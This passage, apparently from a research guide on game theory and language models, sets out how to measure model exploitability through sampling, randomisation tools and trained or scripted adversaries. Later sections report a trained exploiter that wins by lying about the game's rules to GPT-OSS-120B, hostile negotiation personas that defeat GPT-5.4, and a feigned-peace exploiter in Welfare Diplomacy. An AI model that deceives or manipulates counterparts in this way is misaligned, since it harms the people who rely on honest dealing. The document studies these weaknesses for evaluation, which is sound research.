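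The number of replies needed depends on whether researchers want to estimate a model's strategy across all prompt versions or for a single one. Foster collected 40 replies per prompt version from the open-weight models and 10 from the frontier models, which cost more to run. Over 12 versions, that gives 480 or 120 replies for each decision, with a 95 percent margin of 4.5 or 9 percentage points when the true share is near one half. But the opponent's best response may differ from prompt to prompt, and for a single prompt the same formula gives margins of about 15 and 31 points.

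These models are so predictable that their strategies are easier to estimate. If all 40 replies to a prompt are the same, the other action very probably has a probability below about 7 percent. With ten identical replies, that bound rises to about 26 percent. Guo and colleagues used 100 replies per prompt and found nearly the same shares in a check with 1,000. A sample of 100 is more than enough to detect a model that plays rock two thirds of the time, but too small to detect a lean of a few percentage points.

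A large number of replies can also make an estimate look more certain than it is, because replies to the same version of a prompt resemble each other. For the immediate answers at k = 4 and k = 8, Foster tested whether the 12 versions of a prompt shared one choice probability and rejected this in 35 of 36 cases. The study's regressions therefore treat each version as one cluster. Even with many replies to each version, 12 versions give limited evidence about how a model would answer a new one.

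### Unusable answers, temperature and reasoning

Some replies contain no usable choice because they are in the wrong format, name a letter that the prompt didn't offer, are refusals, or hit the length limit. Foster counts these as invalid and draws replacements. This is harmless only if a reply's validity is unrelated to the choice the model would have made.

In an early run with a limit of 16,384 tokens, Qwen3.8 27B ran out of space in 285 of 3,024 replies. Nearly all of these were at k = 4 and k = 8, where they made up about one in seven replies. If all the missing replies had chosen the same action, they would have moved the measured share by up to 14 points. Doubling the limit reduced the problem to 7 replies in 8,648. In Nemotron's first run with a randomising tool, the model often put its request for a random number in bold or other formatting that the software didn't recognise. Only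 85.5 percent of its replies were valid until Foster relaxed the formatting rule, raised the length limit and started again. A study should at least report the number of unusable replies for each condition and the range of shares possible if all of them had chosen one action or the other.

Raising the temperature mostly fails to fix predictable play. For immediate answers, Foster raised it from 0.25 to the highest setting at which at least 95 percent of replies were valid. Within a single prompt version, the less common action's average share rose from 9.3 to 31.4 percent for Qwen but only from 1.5 to 6.9 percent for Gemma. The extra randomness also pushes each action's share towards one half, whatever the equilibrium is. One half is the equilibrium for Row, but as Column at k = 8, Gemma's share of Left rose from 28 to 32 percent, further from the correct 12.5. A researcher who tested only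 Row could easily mistake the added randomness for more strategic play.

Yang and Zhang set Gemini 2.5 Pro to its maximum temperature of 2 and saw essentially no change in how it followed stated probabilities. In *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails* (2024), Llama-3 answered "heads" in all 660 coin flips at temperatures from 0 to 1. A temperature of zero is not useful for estimating a mixture because the model gives one answer per prompt, so its answers vary only between prompts. Some commercial services don't let the user set the temperature. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran at its provider's default in Foster's study, and in such cases the model version and date are the best available record.

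Reasoning changes the results much more. As Row at k = 8, Qwen chose Top in 65 percent of its immediate answers and 99 percent of its reasoned ones. When the prompt stated the probabilities, turning reasoning on doubled Qwen's average error from 9.1 to 18.4 percentage points. Measurements of exploitability should therefore treat the two modes as different players, even though they use the same weights.

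### What reasoning models do in the game

With reasoning on and no tool, all six models in Foster's study chose Top far more often as Row's prize for it rose, reaching 95 to 99.7 percent at k = 8. If Row chooses Top 96 percent of the time, the rate for human players, a Column player who always chooses Right earns 0.96 × 2u + 0.04 × u = 1.96u, 31 percent more than the 1.5u earned in equilibrium. This gain is nearly as large as the 33 percent from listing order at k = 2, but here the opponent only needs to know the payoffs and doesn't need to see the prompt.

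The models often work out the equilibrium and then don't play it. Foster read 68 randomly chosen replies from the k = 4 and k = 8 games. All 16 from Gemma, all 12 from Qwen and all 20 from Haiku worked on the equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action, though three of Haiku's got the mix wrong or left it unfinished. One Gemma reply stated that equilibrium play would be a coin flip, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. The pattern is consistent, but the sample is small, Foster defined the categories after seeing the replies, and the frontier models' providers release only summaries of the reasoning.

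These replies are not necessarily mistakes. If the opponent plays the equilibrium mix, Top and Bottom earn the same on average, so a player choosing once has no reason to randomize. The model is exploitable only because thousands of copies of it give the same answer. Against an opponent who picks at random, Top is the better choice, earning 4.5u on average at k = 8 while Bottom earns 1.5u. The prompt gives little information about the other participant, so playing Top on the assumption that the opponent is naive is sensible, even though a well-informed opponent could exploit it.

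Gemini's predictions about its opponent were inconsistent across the two roles. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would try for the big prize, and it chose Right in every reply at k = 4 and k = 8. If two copies of Gemini played each other at k = 8, the one playing Column would therefore win 2u almost every time.

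Models playing Column were sometimes close to equilibrium. At k = 8, Gemma chose Left in 14.7 percent of replies and Haiku in 16.7 percent, compared with an equilibrium share of 12.5 percent. The mix seems to come from variation in the reasoning. Some replies chose Right because it has the larger equilibrium probability, and others chose Left because it gives the two players more money in total. The mix isn't another product of counterbalancing, because the share of Left varied little between prompt versions. Row could gain only about 8 percent by exploiting Gemma's mix at k = 8. But Gemma chose Left only slightly more often at k = 4 (16.2 percent), where the equilibrium share is 25 percent, so the near-match at k = 8 looks like a coincidence.

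### Knowing the mixture and carrying it out

A model can fail to randomise because it chooses the wrong probabilities or because it can't follow the right ones. The task with prescribed probabilities isolates the second failure, and in it the models nearly always picked the likelier letter. Yang and Zhang found the same in eight other models. When asked to answer "1" with a probability of 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in 2 of 100 replies. They also gave five models a gene-sequencing problem in which the right policy is to answer "A" 40 percent of the time. All five calculated this figure correctly but almost never answered "A". *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that instruction-tuned models do worse at such sampling than their own base models.

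In Yang and Zhang's version of matching pennies, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 switched abruptly from one action to the other as the equilibrium probability passed one half. If a model always chooses the likelier action in its equilibrium mix, an opponent can work out the best reply from the payoffs alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 neither switched this way nor mixed correctly, so their play has to be measured.

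Telling a model to play the equilibrium may make it easier to beat. *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games* (Silva, 2024) tested Mistral v0.3, an open-weight model that could state the equilibrium of both matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors. The model answered each prompt 1,000 times. The last column below is calculated from its choices, with one point at stake in each round.

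| Game and prompt | Choices | Best response earns |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, plain | heads 77.9%, tails 22.1% | 0.56 |
| Matching pennies, told to play the equilibrium | heads 81.6%, tails 18.4% | 0.63 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, plain | rock 51.6%, paper 0%, scissors 48.4% | 0.48 |
| Rock-paper-scissors, told to play the equilibrium | rock 6.7%, paper 18.7%, scissors 74.6% | 0.56 |

The instruction made the model slightly more exploitable in both games. Silva didn't vary the listing order, so the preference for heads may partly be a preference for the option listed first. The model is also old and weak by current standards, but the result shows that an instruction can change the habit without removing it.

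### Showing a model its earlier choices

A model that can see its previous choices might correct an imbalance in them. Foster tested this by having each model make ten decisions in a row under the same stated probabilities, with its previous choices visible. When the models were told to mix equally, this brought five of the six to between 49 and 55 percent for one of the two letters. These five did so by alternating, switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, so an opponent who always guessed that the model would switch would have been right just as often.

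The sequences were also too even. All 48 of Gemma's contained exactly five of each letter, which a fair coin would produce in about 12 of 48. When told to choose one letter a third of the time, Gemma chose it exactly three times out of ten in 44 of 48 sequences, where chance would again give about 12. Qwen matched the requested proportions in much the same way. When the probabilities were unequal, the frontier models and Nemotron still chose the more likely letter almost every time, even though they could see their earlier choices.

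Asking for several answers in a single reply has a similar effect. Yang and Zhang found that the first answer still followed the more likely option and that later answers compensated for it. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) treats sample generation as a surprising strength of larger models, because their samples sometimes match the target distribution more closely than those of a true random sampler. This is a weakness in a game, because an opponent who knows that a player always chooses each of two options five times in ten rounds can predict the tenth choice from the first nine.

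Overall frequencies aren't enough to estimate a model's strategy when the model can see its history. A player who cycles from rock to paper to scissors uses each action a third of the time, but an opponent who notices the pattern can then win every round. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025), which had six models play 50-round matches of rock-paper-scissors, sorts each move by whether the player repeats the previous action, switches to the action that beats it, or switches to the action that loses to it.

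### Giving the model a source of randomness

Foster's random-number tool returns a number between 0 and 1. Models could request up to four numbers per decision and chose whether and how to use them. On the task with stated probabilities, the models used the tool almost every time, which largely corrected their answers.

In the game, use of the tool varied widely. At k = 2, every model drew a number in at least 96 percent of its decisions. At k = 8, Haiku still did so in 99 percent, but Gemini did so in only 38 percent and Gemma in 2 percent. Gemma seems to have used the tool as a tie-breaker when the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either action. At k = 8, it apparently evaluated the payoffs as favoring Top, so it kept choosing Top.

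Even with the tool, a model can aim for the wrong mixture. Silva asked Mistral v0.3 to make its choice in Python code, and for standard matching pennies it correctly wrote a program that picks heads or tails with equal probability. Silva then raised the opponent's prize for matching on heads from 1 point to 7. The model should now play heads only one time in five, but it wrote the same program. It was still very exploitable despite randomizing perfectly, because the opponent could earn 3 points a round by always playing heads, compared with 0.6 in equilibrium.

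*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) gives the model a random choice in every round, so the model only has to decide whether to use it. The stronger of the five models stopped randomising when they faced weak opponents, which is reasonable because a player who always randomises gives up the chance to exploit a predictable opponent. A model that rarely uses the random choice may therefore still understand mixed strategies. Testing for that understanding requires an opponent who would exploit predictable play, or at least a prompt that describes one.

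Models may not need an external tool to carry out a mixture. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) has the model write a random-looking string and then derive its choice from it. The paper reports that this let a model defend against a strong opponent in 100-game matches of rock-paper-scissors. Foster's finding that models can't carry out a mixture without a tool applies to models that receive no such instruction.

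### Calculating the opponent's gain

The last step is to calculate exploitability from the counted answers. Finding the action that would have earned the opponent the most against those answers, and reporting what it earned, overstates exploitability because the opponent profits from chance variation in the sample. Suppose a model plays Row perfectly, choosing Top half the time, and a researcher collects ten replies to a prompt. The replies will usually not split exactly five and five, so an opponent who picks the better action after seeing them will appear to gain about 8 percent over the equilibrium payoff, on average, even though the model has no weakness. With 40 replies the false gain is still about 4 percent, which is as large as some of the real effects.

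Foster avoids this with a split-half estimate, which divides the replies to each prompt into two random halves. It uses one half to choose the opponent's best action and calculates what that action earns against the other half, so luck in the first half can't raise the score in the second. For a model that mixes perfectly, the expected gain is zero, and individual estimates can be negative. The gains below are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles, all three multipliers and all prompt versions.

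| Model | Decisions using the tool at k = 8 | Chose Top as Row at k = 8, without and with the tool | Opponent's gain without the tool | Opponent's gain with the tool (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 99% | 95%, 55% | 25.8% | −1.5% (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 85% | 98%, 58% | 23.6% | 3.7% (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56% | 99%, 74% | 21.5% | 3.9% (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 99%, 78% | 15.9% | 6.6% (4.0 to 9.2) |
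| Gemma 4 31B | 2% | 100%, 99% | 24.1% | 11.1% (8.9 to 13.3) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 93% | 97%, 53% | 56.2% | 13.7% (10.1 to 17.3) |

Access to the tool reduced the gain for every model. The remaining gain was not distinguishable from zero only for Haiku and Luna. Luna's estimate of 3.7 percent is almost the same as Qwen's 3.9 percent, but Qwen's interval is narrower because it has four times as many replies. The table therefore doesn't show that Luna is safe and Qwen isn't.

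The opponent also has less information about the frontier models, because it chooses its action after seeing five replies to each prompt, compared with 20 for the open-weight models. With five replies, it will more often pick the wrong action and miss a small weakness. Foster therefore also puts bounds on what an opponent who knew each model's exact probabilities could earn. With the tool, the bounds are 0 to 14.3 percent for Haiku and 0 to 18.5 percent for Luna. A fairer comparison between the two groups would use the same number of replies from each model.

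Nemotron's result shows why a researcher should calculate payoffs as well as distances from equilibrium. With the tool, its choice frequencies were off by 5.4 percentage points on average, compared with 19.1 for Gemma, yet it was at least as exploitable, mostly because of its play as Column at k = 8. There it chose Left 30.6 percent of the time instead of the equilibrium 12.5 percent. Row can then earn 0.306 × 8u + 0.694 × u = 3.14u by always choosing Top, compared with 1.875u in equilibrium, a gain of 68 percent. Averaged over the six combinations of role and multiplier, that gain accounts for about 11 of Nemotron's 13.7 points. Gemma's error as Row at k = 8 was much larger, at 49 percentage points, but let Column gain only 33 percent.

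The same caution applies to Guo and colleagues' comparison, which scores each model by its total variation distance from the equal mix (half the sum of the absolute differences in choice frequencies). The rock-heavy player from earlier and a player who throws rock half the time, paper a third and scissors a sixth are both at a distance of one sixth, but the first loses 0.25 a round to a best response and the second loses 0.33.

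These calculations are simple because the games last one round, so the opponent's best response is a single action that a researcher can find by comparing two or three averages. In a repeated game, the opponent's strategy can depend on everything that has happened so far, and a table of choice frequencies isn't enough to find the best strategy.

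## Choosing or training an opponent

Exploitability depends on the best possible opponent, but researchers usually have to use a weaker one. If an opponent earns an average of 2 points a round from a model, the best opponent would earn at least 2, so any opponent's average payoff is a lower bound on what the best one could earn. An opponent that profits therefore proves that the model has a weakness, but when an opponent fails to profit, a better one may still be able to exploit the model.

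The bound holds for the average over many games, because an opponent can do well by luck in a small sample. The precaution behind Foster's split-half estimate, choosing the opponent on one set of games and scoring it on new ones, works for every kind of opponent.

The opponent's goal also has to match the measure. It has to minimise the model's payoff if the measure is the shortfall below the security level, and maximise its own payoff if the measure is the opponent's gain. In the eight-round prisoner's dilemma, an opponent that maximises its own payoff against tit-for-tat leaves tit-for-tat with 21 points, while a constant defector holds it to 7, just below its security level of 8. A researcher who looked only at the first match would miss this shortfall.

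Researchers have four main options, which differ in cost and in the access they need.

| Opponent | What it needs from the model | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response | Its action probabilities in every situation | The number of situations grows too fast |
| Local best response | Its action probabilities in the situations that come up | It misses plans that take several moves to pay off |
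| Fixed exploit pool | Its moves | It misses weaknesses that nobody anticipated |
| Exploiter trained by reinforcement learning | Its moves, in thousands of games | Training can stall before it finds a weakness |

### Exact best responses

Kuhn poker is small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in 1 chip and receives one card. The first player can check or bet 1 more chip. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player can check or bet, and the first player calls or folds if there is a bet. If neither player folds, the higher card wins.

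Suppose a model in the second seat bets or calls only when it holds the king. An opponent who knows this should fold whenever the model answers a check with a bet, because the model must have the king. The opponent then has only one choice left for each card, which is whether to open with a bet or a check. The table gives the opponent's average winnings over the two cards that the model might hold.

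| Opponent's card | Bet | Check, and fold to a bet | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2 | (−1 − 1)/2 = −1 | Bet |
| Queen | (1 − 2)/2 = −1/2 | (1 − 1)/2 = 0 | Check |
| King | 1 | 1 | Either |

Betting with the jack is a bluff. It wins 1 chip when the model folds a queen and loses 2 when the model calls with the king, which is better on average than losing 1 chip every time. Betting with the queen gains nothing, because the model folds only the jack, which the queen beats anyway.

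The opponent holds each card a third of the time and so wins (−1/2 + 0 + 1)/3 = 1/6 of a chip per hand. If both sides played perfectly, the first player would lose 1/18. The model's exploitability is therefore 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9 of a chip per hand.

This figure applies if players want to maximize their average winnings. In *EpiAgent* (2026), models play five rounds of Kuhn poker, and the prompt states that whoever has the most chips at the end wins. A player who is behind before the last hand should therefore take risks that would lose chips on average, which changes both the best response and the exploitability.

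The calculation needs the model's probabilities in six situations: each of the three cards, after a check or a bet. A researcher can estimate these by asking the model repeatedly. For somewhat larger games, a computer works backwards from the end of the game in the same way. Timbers and colleagues put the time for Leduc poker at 30 millionths of a second when the strategy is stored as a table. But two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160 decision points, too many for an exact calculation.

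With language models, collecting the answers becomes impractical long before the arithmetic does. An eight-round prisoner's dilemma has 21,845 possible histories after which the model might have to choose a move, so collecting 40 replies to each would require almost 900,000 replies. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt needs only 255 prompts, because the opponent's past moves determine its own.

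For other models, a researcher could assume that the model's move depends only on the previous round. This leaves five situations, the opening and the four possible outcomes of a round. If the model also retaliates for moves in earlier rounds, the resulting opponent won't be the best one, but playing it against the real model still gives a valid lower bound on the model's exploitability. Once players can send each other messages, there are too many possible actions to list, so a researcher can't calculate the best opponent exactly.

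### Local best responses

A local best response looks only a short way ahead. In the poker version that Timbers and colleagues describe, a program uses the other player's known strategy to infer which cards they probably hold, searches a few moves ahead, and uses a rule of thumb to estimate the rest. This program exploited a surprising number of winners of the annual computer poker competition.

The method's reliance on a rule of thumb is also a weakness. Timbers and colleagues compared the method with a trained exploiter against three very simple players in a simplified version of no-limit hold'em, where each player's exact exploitability is known.

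| Player under test | Share of exploitability that local best response found | Share that the trained exploiter found |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 99.7% | 100% |
| Always calls | 99.1% | 69% |
| Plays at random | 64.6% | 98.9% |

The rule of thumb assumes that the other player will keep calling, so it works almost perfectly against one who does. Allowing the local program more bet sizes sometimes made it do worse, which could never happen with a true best response.

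An opponent that looks only one move ahead does especially badly in games with reciprocity. In the prisoner's dilemma, it always defects, which earns 12 points over eight rounds against tit-for-tat, while a best response earns 26.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) used a local method for Diplomacy, a seven-player board game about controlling Europe. Players move all their units at once, and a turn can have from 10^21 to 10^64 legal combinations of moves. The method samples a few candidate moves and a few sets of moves by the other players, then picks the candidate with the best estimated position one turn later. The strongest of these exploiters won 48 percent of games against six copies of a trained agent, compared with the one in seven expected of an equally strong player.

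Those exploiters used the target's own network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Anthony and colleagues also tried a version with less access, which used a network that imitates human players, position estimates from a separate training run, and only a few samples of the target's play. This version did worse as the targets trained for longer, but the strongest exploiter's results hardly changed. Apparently, longer training made the weaknesses harder to find but didn't remove them.

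### Fixed exploit pools

To test a model with an exploit pool, the researcher lists some adversaries, plays each against the model, and reports the best result any of them achieves. This takes few resources and needs no special access to the model. Arumugam and colleagues use such a pool, so their zeros in Kuhn poker apply only to the adversaries they listed.

Three reasonable-looking opponents for the king-only player show how much a pool can miss.

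| First player | Chips per hand | Gain over −1/18 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks, then calls any bet | −1/3 | −5/18 |
| Plays an equilibrium strategy | −1/18 | 0 |
| Always bets | 0 | 1/18 |
| Best response | 1/6 | 4/18 |

A pool of the first three opponents would find a quarter of the model's exploitability. The equilibrium player finds none of it, because never bluffing with a jack and never calling with a queen hurt the model only if its opponent adjusts to them, and an equilibrium player doesn't.

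With language models, a researcher can also create adversaries by changing a prompt. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests buyers against a seller with one of three hostile personas, including one that begs for a higher price and one that insults the buyer. Against one persona, GPT-5.4 earned almost nothing even at its high reasoning setting. A buyer trained on negotiation kept a positive surplus against all three. A pool of strategies without dialogue, such as "always defect", would not have revealed GPT-5.4's weakness, because it is a weakness to the seller's wording.

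Other models can also serve as a pool of opponents. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) has five models bargain in all 25 pairings of buyer and seller. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) uses selection algorithms that learn, over 300 rounds, which model from a portfolio to play against a fixed model. This is an easy way to get an opponent that adapts. However, it can't find an exploit that no model in the portfolio would play, and each algorithm ran with only one seed (the number that sets a run's random choices). The paper also finds that the results are specific to each game, so a good opponent in one game may be a poor one in another.

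A pool of adversaries becomes a less reliable test once it is used for training, because a model can learn to beat only those adversaries. Li and colleagues raise this problem for their search algorithms. They replace the benchmark opponent with the current champion each time the candidates learn to beat that opponent. A study that trains against a pool should at least test against adversaries outside it.

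### Exploiters trained by reinforcement learning

The most general option is to freeze the model and train an opponent against it. Because the frozen model is a fixed part of the game, standard reinforcement learning applies. The opponent plays many games and becomes more likely to repeat choices that led to high rewards.

Timbers and colleagues combined this with search. Their exploiter had access to the target's strategy and used it to work out what hidden cards the target might hold and to simulate replies. In small games where the exact exploitability is known, the neural-network version found between 86 and 97 percent of it. But it was five million times slower than the exact calculation in Leduc poker, so it is worth using only where exact calculation is impossible.

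Timbers and colleagues then attacked versions of AlphaZero, a board-game program, that they had trained themselves. In chess, the exploiter beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps but none from 100,000 steps onwards. The later versions can't have been perfect, since the strongest lost to all but the weaker settings of the chess program Stockfish. They think the exploiter failed against these versions because it never won a game and so had nothing to learn from. A failed attack of this kind is very weak evidence that the target is hard to exploit.

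In Go, the exploiter succeeded no matter how much AlphaZero searched before each move. But the exploit depended on how the software scored games. The exploiter kept playing until the board was nearly full, AlphaZero passed too early, and the automatic scoring awarded the game to the exploiter. Human players would have removed the dead stones and given AlphaZero the win. Researchers therefore need to read the games as well as the scores, because an exploiter can win through a bug in the test instead of a weakness in the model.

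The exploit took significantly longer to find when AlphaZero searched more, and the attacks used 68 specialised processors for a day. Few opponents would use that much computation, so the exploiter's payoff after different amounts of training is more informative than its final payoff alone.

Such curves still need careful interpretation. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained exploiters against successive versions of a program that plays Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. In a small three-player version, the exploiter earned about 1.0 units a round against an early version of the program and 0.25 against later ones. The later versions may have had smaller weaknesses, or the exploiter may have needed more training to find them. In the fighting game Street Fighter, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trained each exploiter until it stopped improving. The exploiters eventually won more than half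 their matches against agents from every training method, including methods designed to make agents robust.

An exploiter can also fail because of its training settings. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (2026) trained sellers of four sizes, from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. For the two smaller sizes, tripling the learning rate (the size of each training update) gave better results after 56 steps than the original rate gave after 104. For the two larger sizes, there was no detectable difference. The aim was to produce good negotiators, not to measure the buyers' weaknesses, but the same problem could affect exploiters. Someone who trained a small exploiter at only one learning rate could easily conclude that the target was robust when the exploiter was just learning slowly.

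Training a new exploiter for every target takes a lot of compute. An alternative is to train a single exploiter that adapts during play. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker agent against past versions of itself and a fixed set of deliberately flawed players, and gave it the record of earlier hands. In Kuhn poker, it won about 0.38 big blinds (the standard betting unit) a hand from the flawed players, compared with 0.03 for an agent trained only against a league of strong past versions. Against unfamiliar flawed players, its average winnings in chips barely rose during training, but its winnings as a share of what a best response would have won from each player rose steadily. The two measures differ because a large increase in that share adds few chips to the average when even a best response would win little from the player.

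Freezing the target rules out attacks that work by influencing what it learns. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) shows that a language model can steer an opponent that is still learning into habits that benefit the first model, in games including the prisoner's dilemma and matching pennies. A frozen target is the right test for a deployed model whose weights don't change, but not for one that keeps training on its interactions.

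### An early test with seven players

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) tested language models in a version of Diplomacy that rewards peace. Each year, players score the number of supply centres they control minus their number of military units. Everybody does well if everybody disarms, but a country without an army is easy to invade.

To measure exploitability, they compared what a player earns by exploiting the others with what the same player earns when all seven seats use the tested model. For a coalition C of one or two exploiters:

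E = max over C of min over i in C of [payoff of i when C exploits − payoff of i when nobody does]

This is the opponent's gain described earlier, with the self-play payoff as the reference. In the eight-round prisoner's dilemma, a single exploiter playing a best response would gain 2 points a round against always cooperating, 0.25 against tit-for-tat and 0 against always defecting.

The exploiter combined two existing players, GPT-4 and a policy that Anthony and colleagues had trained for ordinary Diplomacy. It played peacefully as GPT-4 until the other players were down to ten units or three years had passed, then switched to the trained policy and started conquering. When it held more than ten supply centres, or two years remained, it switched back to GPT-4 to disarm and collect points.

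One such defector was enough to exploit the other players. Two exploiters gained less by this measure, because they shared the conquered territory and the measure counts the less successful of the two. The models often disarmed next to an obviously aggressive neighbour, and kept attributing peaceful motives to exploiters after the attacks had started.

The result is convincing evidence that a weakness existed, but the size of the gain is uncertain. Mukobi and colleagues played only one game for each set of exploiters and reported the best set, so luck may have inflated the figure. But a hand-built exploiter with fixed switching rules is surely far from a best response, so a stronger one might have gained more. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, are also several generations old.

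Mukobi and colleagues first tried prompting language models to exploit the others, which was much less effective. Newer models may be better at this, at least in small games. Shadarevian and colleagues had models play card games against simple programs and scored the models' play from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best. In the five games with exact solutions, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 1.0 when they could read the opponent's program and between 0.7 and 0.8 when they couldn't. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.53 either way. So a strong prompted model can exploit a target well if it knows the target's strategy, but a language model's strategy isn't available as a readable program.

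### Training language models to exploit each other

Piche and colleagues (November 2025, later revised) give the clearest example of a trained exploiter attacking a frozen language model. They use three ten-round games.

The prisoner's dilemma has the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each item is worth 1 or 10 points to a player, and both can see all the values. They simultaneously propose how many of each item to take, and if together they ask for more than there are, each gets a share in proportion to their request. Suppose ten hats are worth 10 points each to one player and 1 to the other. If both ask for all ten, they get five each and earn 55 points in total, but giving them all to the player who values them more would earn 100.

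Trust-and-Split adds conversation to the task of dividing ten coins. Each of the two players has a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange one message each, then propose how to split the coins. They do best over time by telling the truth about their hands and letting whoever has the winning hand take all the coins.

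Piche and colleagues first trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by having them play against themselves. The method, multi-agent GRPO, runs several games from the same starting conditions and reinforces choices that led to above-average payoffs. Each side maximises only its own payoff. All the models ended up greedy in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, they started more cooperative and drifted towards defection. In Trust-and-Split, they told the truth about their hands but then asked for all the coins.

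They then used the same method to train Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B in Trust-and-Split. The exploiter did badly at first, but it began to profit after about 50 training steps (roughly 3,200 games, at 64 per step), and the gap kept widening. One of its tactics was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock and that GPT-OSS-120B should therefore ask for fewer coins. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. In an example printed in the paper, its reasoning covers the arithmetic but not whether the claim is true.

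GPT-OSS-120B ran at its low reasoning setting and might have caught the lie at a higher one. The attack needed only the target's messages and moves, so it also works on commercial models. A similar exploiter began to profit from OpenAI's GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps and cost about $300 in access fees, although this was a single run.

The same attack failed against agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method that takes into account how the opponent will learn. Ordinary training weights each choice by its advantage A, meaning how much better the game went afterwards than in comparable games. Advantage Alignment adds a term that depends on the opponent:

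weight at round t = A(own, t) + βγ × A(opponent, t) × S

S is the sum of the agent's own advantages in earlier rounds, with recent rounds counting more, γ is the discount factor, and β scales the new term. Suppose a generous choice has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for the opponent, with β = 1 and γ = 0.9. If the earlier rounds went well and S is 2, the weight is −1 + 5.4 = 4.4, so training makes generosity more likely. If they went badly and S is −2, the weight is −6.4, so training makes generosity less likely. The agent therefore learns to reward opponents after good rounds and punish them after bad ones, much like tit-for-tat. When β was set to zero, the agent became greedy in every run.

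The table gives the average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split. The cooperators were trained on the sum of both players' payoffs.

| Player | Partner | Player's payoff | Partner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
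| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |

A player who always asks for all ten coins gets at least five, whatever the opponent does, and averages at least 27.5 points. Nobody can do better against an opponent who does the same, so 27.5 is the security level. Against greedy agents, the cooperators fall 10 points short of it, and the Advantage Alignment agents only 1.3. When Piche and colleagues trained new exploiters against frozen Advantage Alignment agents, the exploiters could not gain an advantage and learned to cooperate.

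Two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs turned greedy. If the exploiters also faced those two agents, the agents resisted simply because a player who always asks for everything leaves an exploiter little to gain. Piche and colleagues also tried the method on Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the settings they had used for Qwen. All three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed answers. So the method can produce a robust agent, but not yet reliably or for every model.

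The contrast between the two targets is mainly useful as a check on the exploiter. The attack on GPT-OSS-120B is a positive control, which shows that the exploiter can find a weakness when there is one. Without it, a failed attack on a new model could mean that the exploiter doesn't work. The attack on Advantage Alignment is a negative control, which shows that the exploiter doesn't find a weakness in every target. The contrast doesn't show that Advantage Alignment makes a better general model than GPT-OSS-120B, because the Advantage Alignment agents had trained on this game.

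### What to report

Researchers who report a result from a trained exploiter should also report its training budget, including the number of games it played against the target, the computing time and the settings they tried. Piche and colleagues list about 56 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor for each run against GPT-OSS-120B, and about 12 hours for each run against an Advantage Alignment agent. The Advantage Alignment agent is smaller and probably just answers faster, but hours alone can't rule out that the exploiter had less practice against it, so readers need the number of games to compare the two attacks.

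Several seeds are necessary because training sometimes fails for no obvious reason. The best run, scored on new games, gives the tightest lower bound on exploitability, and the share of runs that succeed shows how reliably an adversary could repeat the attack. Confidence intervals should treat each training run as one observation, because playing more games with the same exploiter doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* does this by resampling whole seeds.

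The report should also specify what access the exploiter had to the model. An opponent that sees the model's probabilities, private reasoning or exact prompt is stronger than one that sees only its moves. The results from Diplomacy suggest that a model can improve against opponents with little information while staying just as exploitable by those with more.

Scripted players make good controls because the best-response payoffs against them are known. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, an exploiter should earn 32 points from tit-for-tat by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last. If it earns 30, it hasn't learned to defect in the last round, and if it earns 14, it is stuck defecting in every round. A score above 32 means the scoring is wrong. In Kuhn poker, an exploiter in the first seat should win 1/6 of a chip per hand from the king-only player and lose 1/18 of a chip per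 hand to an equilibrium player.

The positive control also has to be hard enough to exploit. Beating a player who always cooperates takes almost no skill, and an exploiter that can do it may still miss a weakness like GPT-OSS-120B's, which took thousands of games to find and required lying. For games with conversation, GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning effort and an Advantage Alignment agent are reasonable controls, provided the researcher first checks that the Advantage Alignment agent isn't one of the greedy ones.

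## Comparing model families

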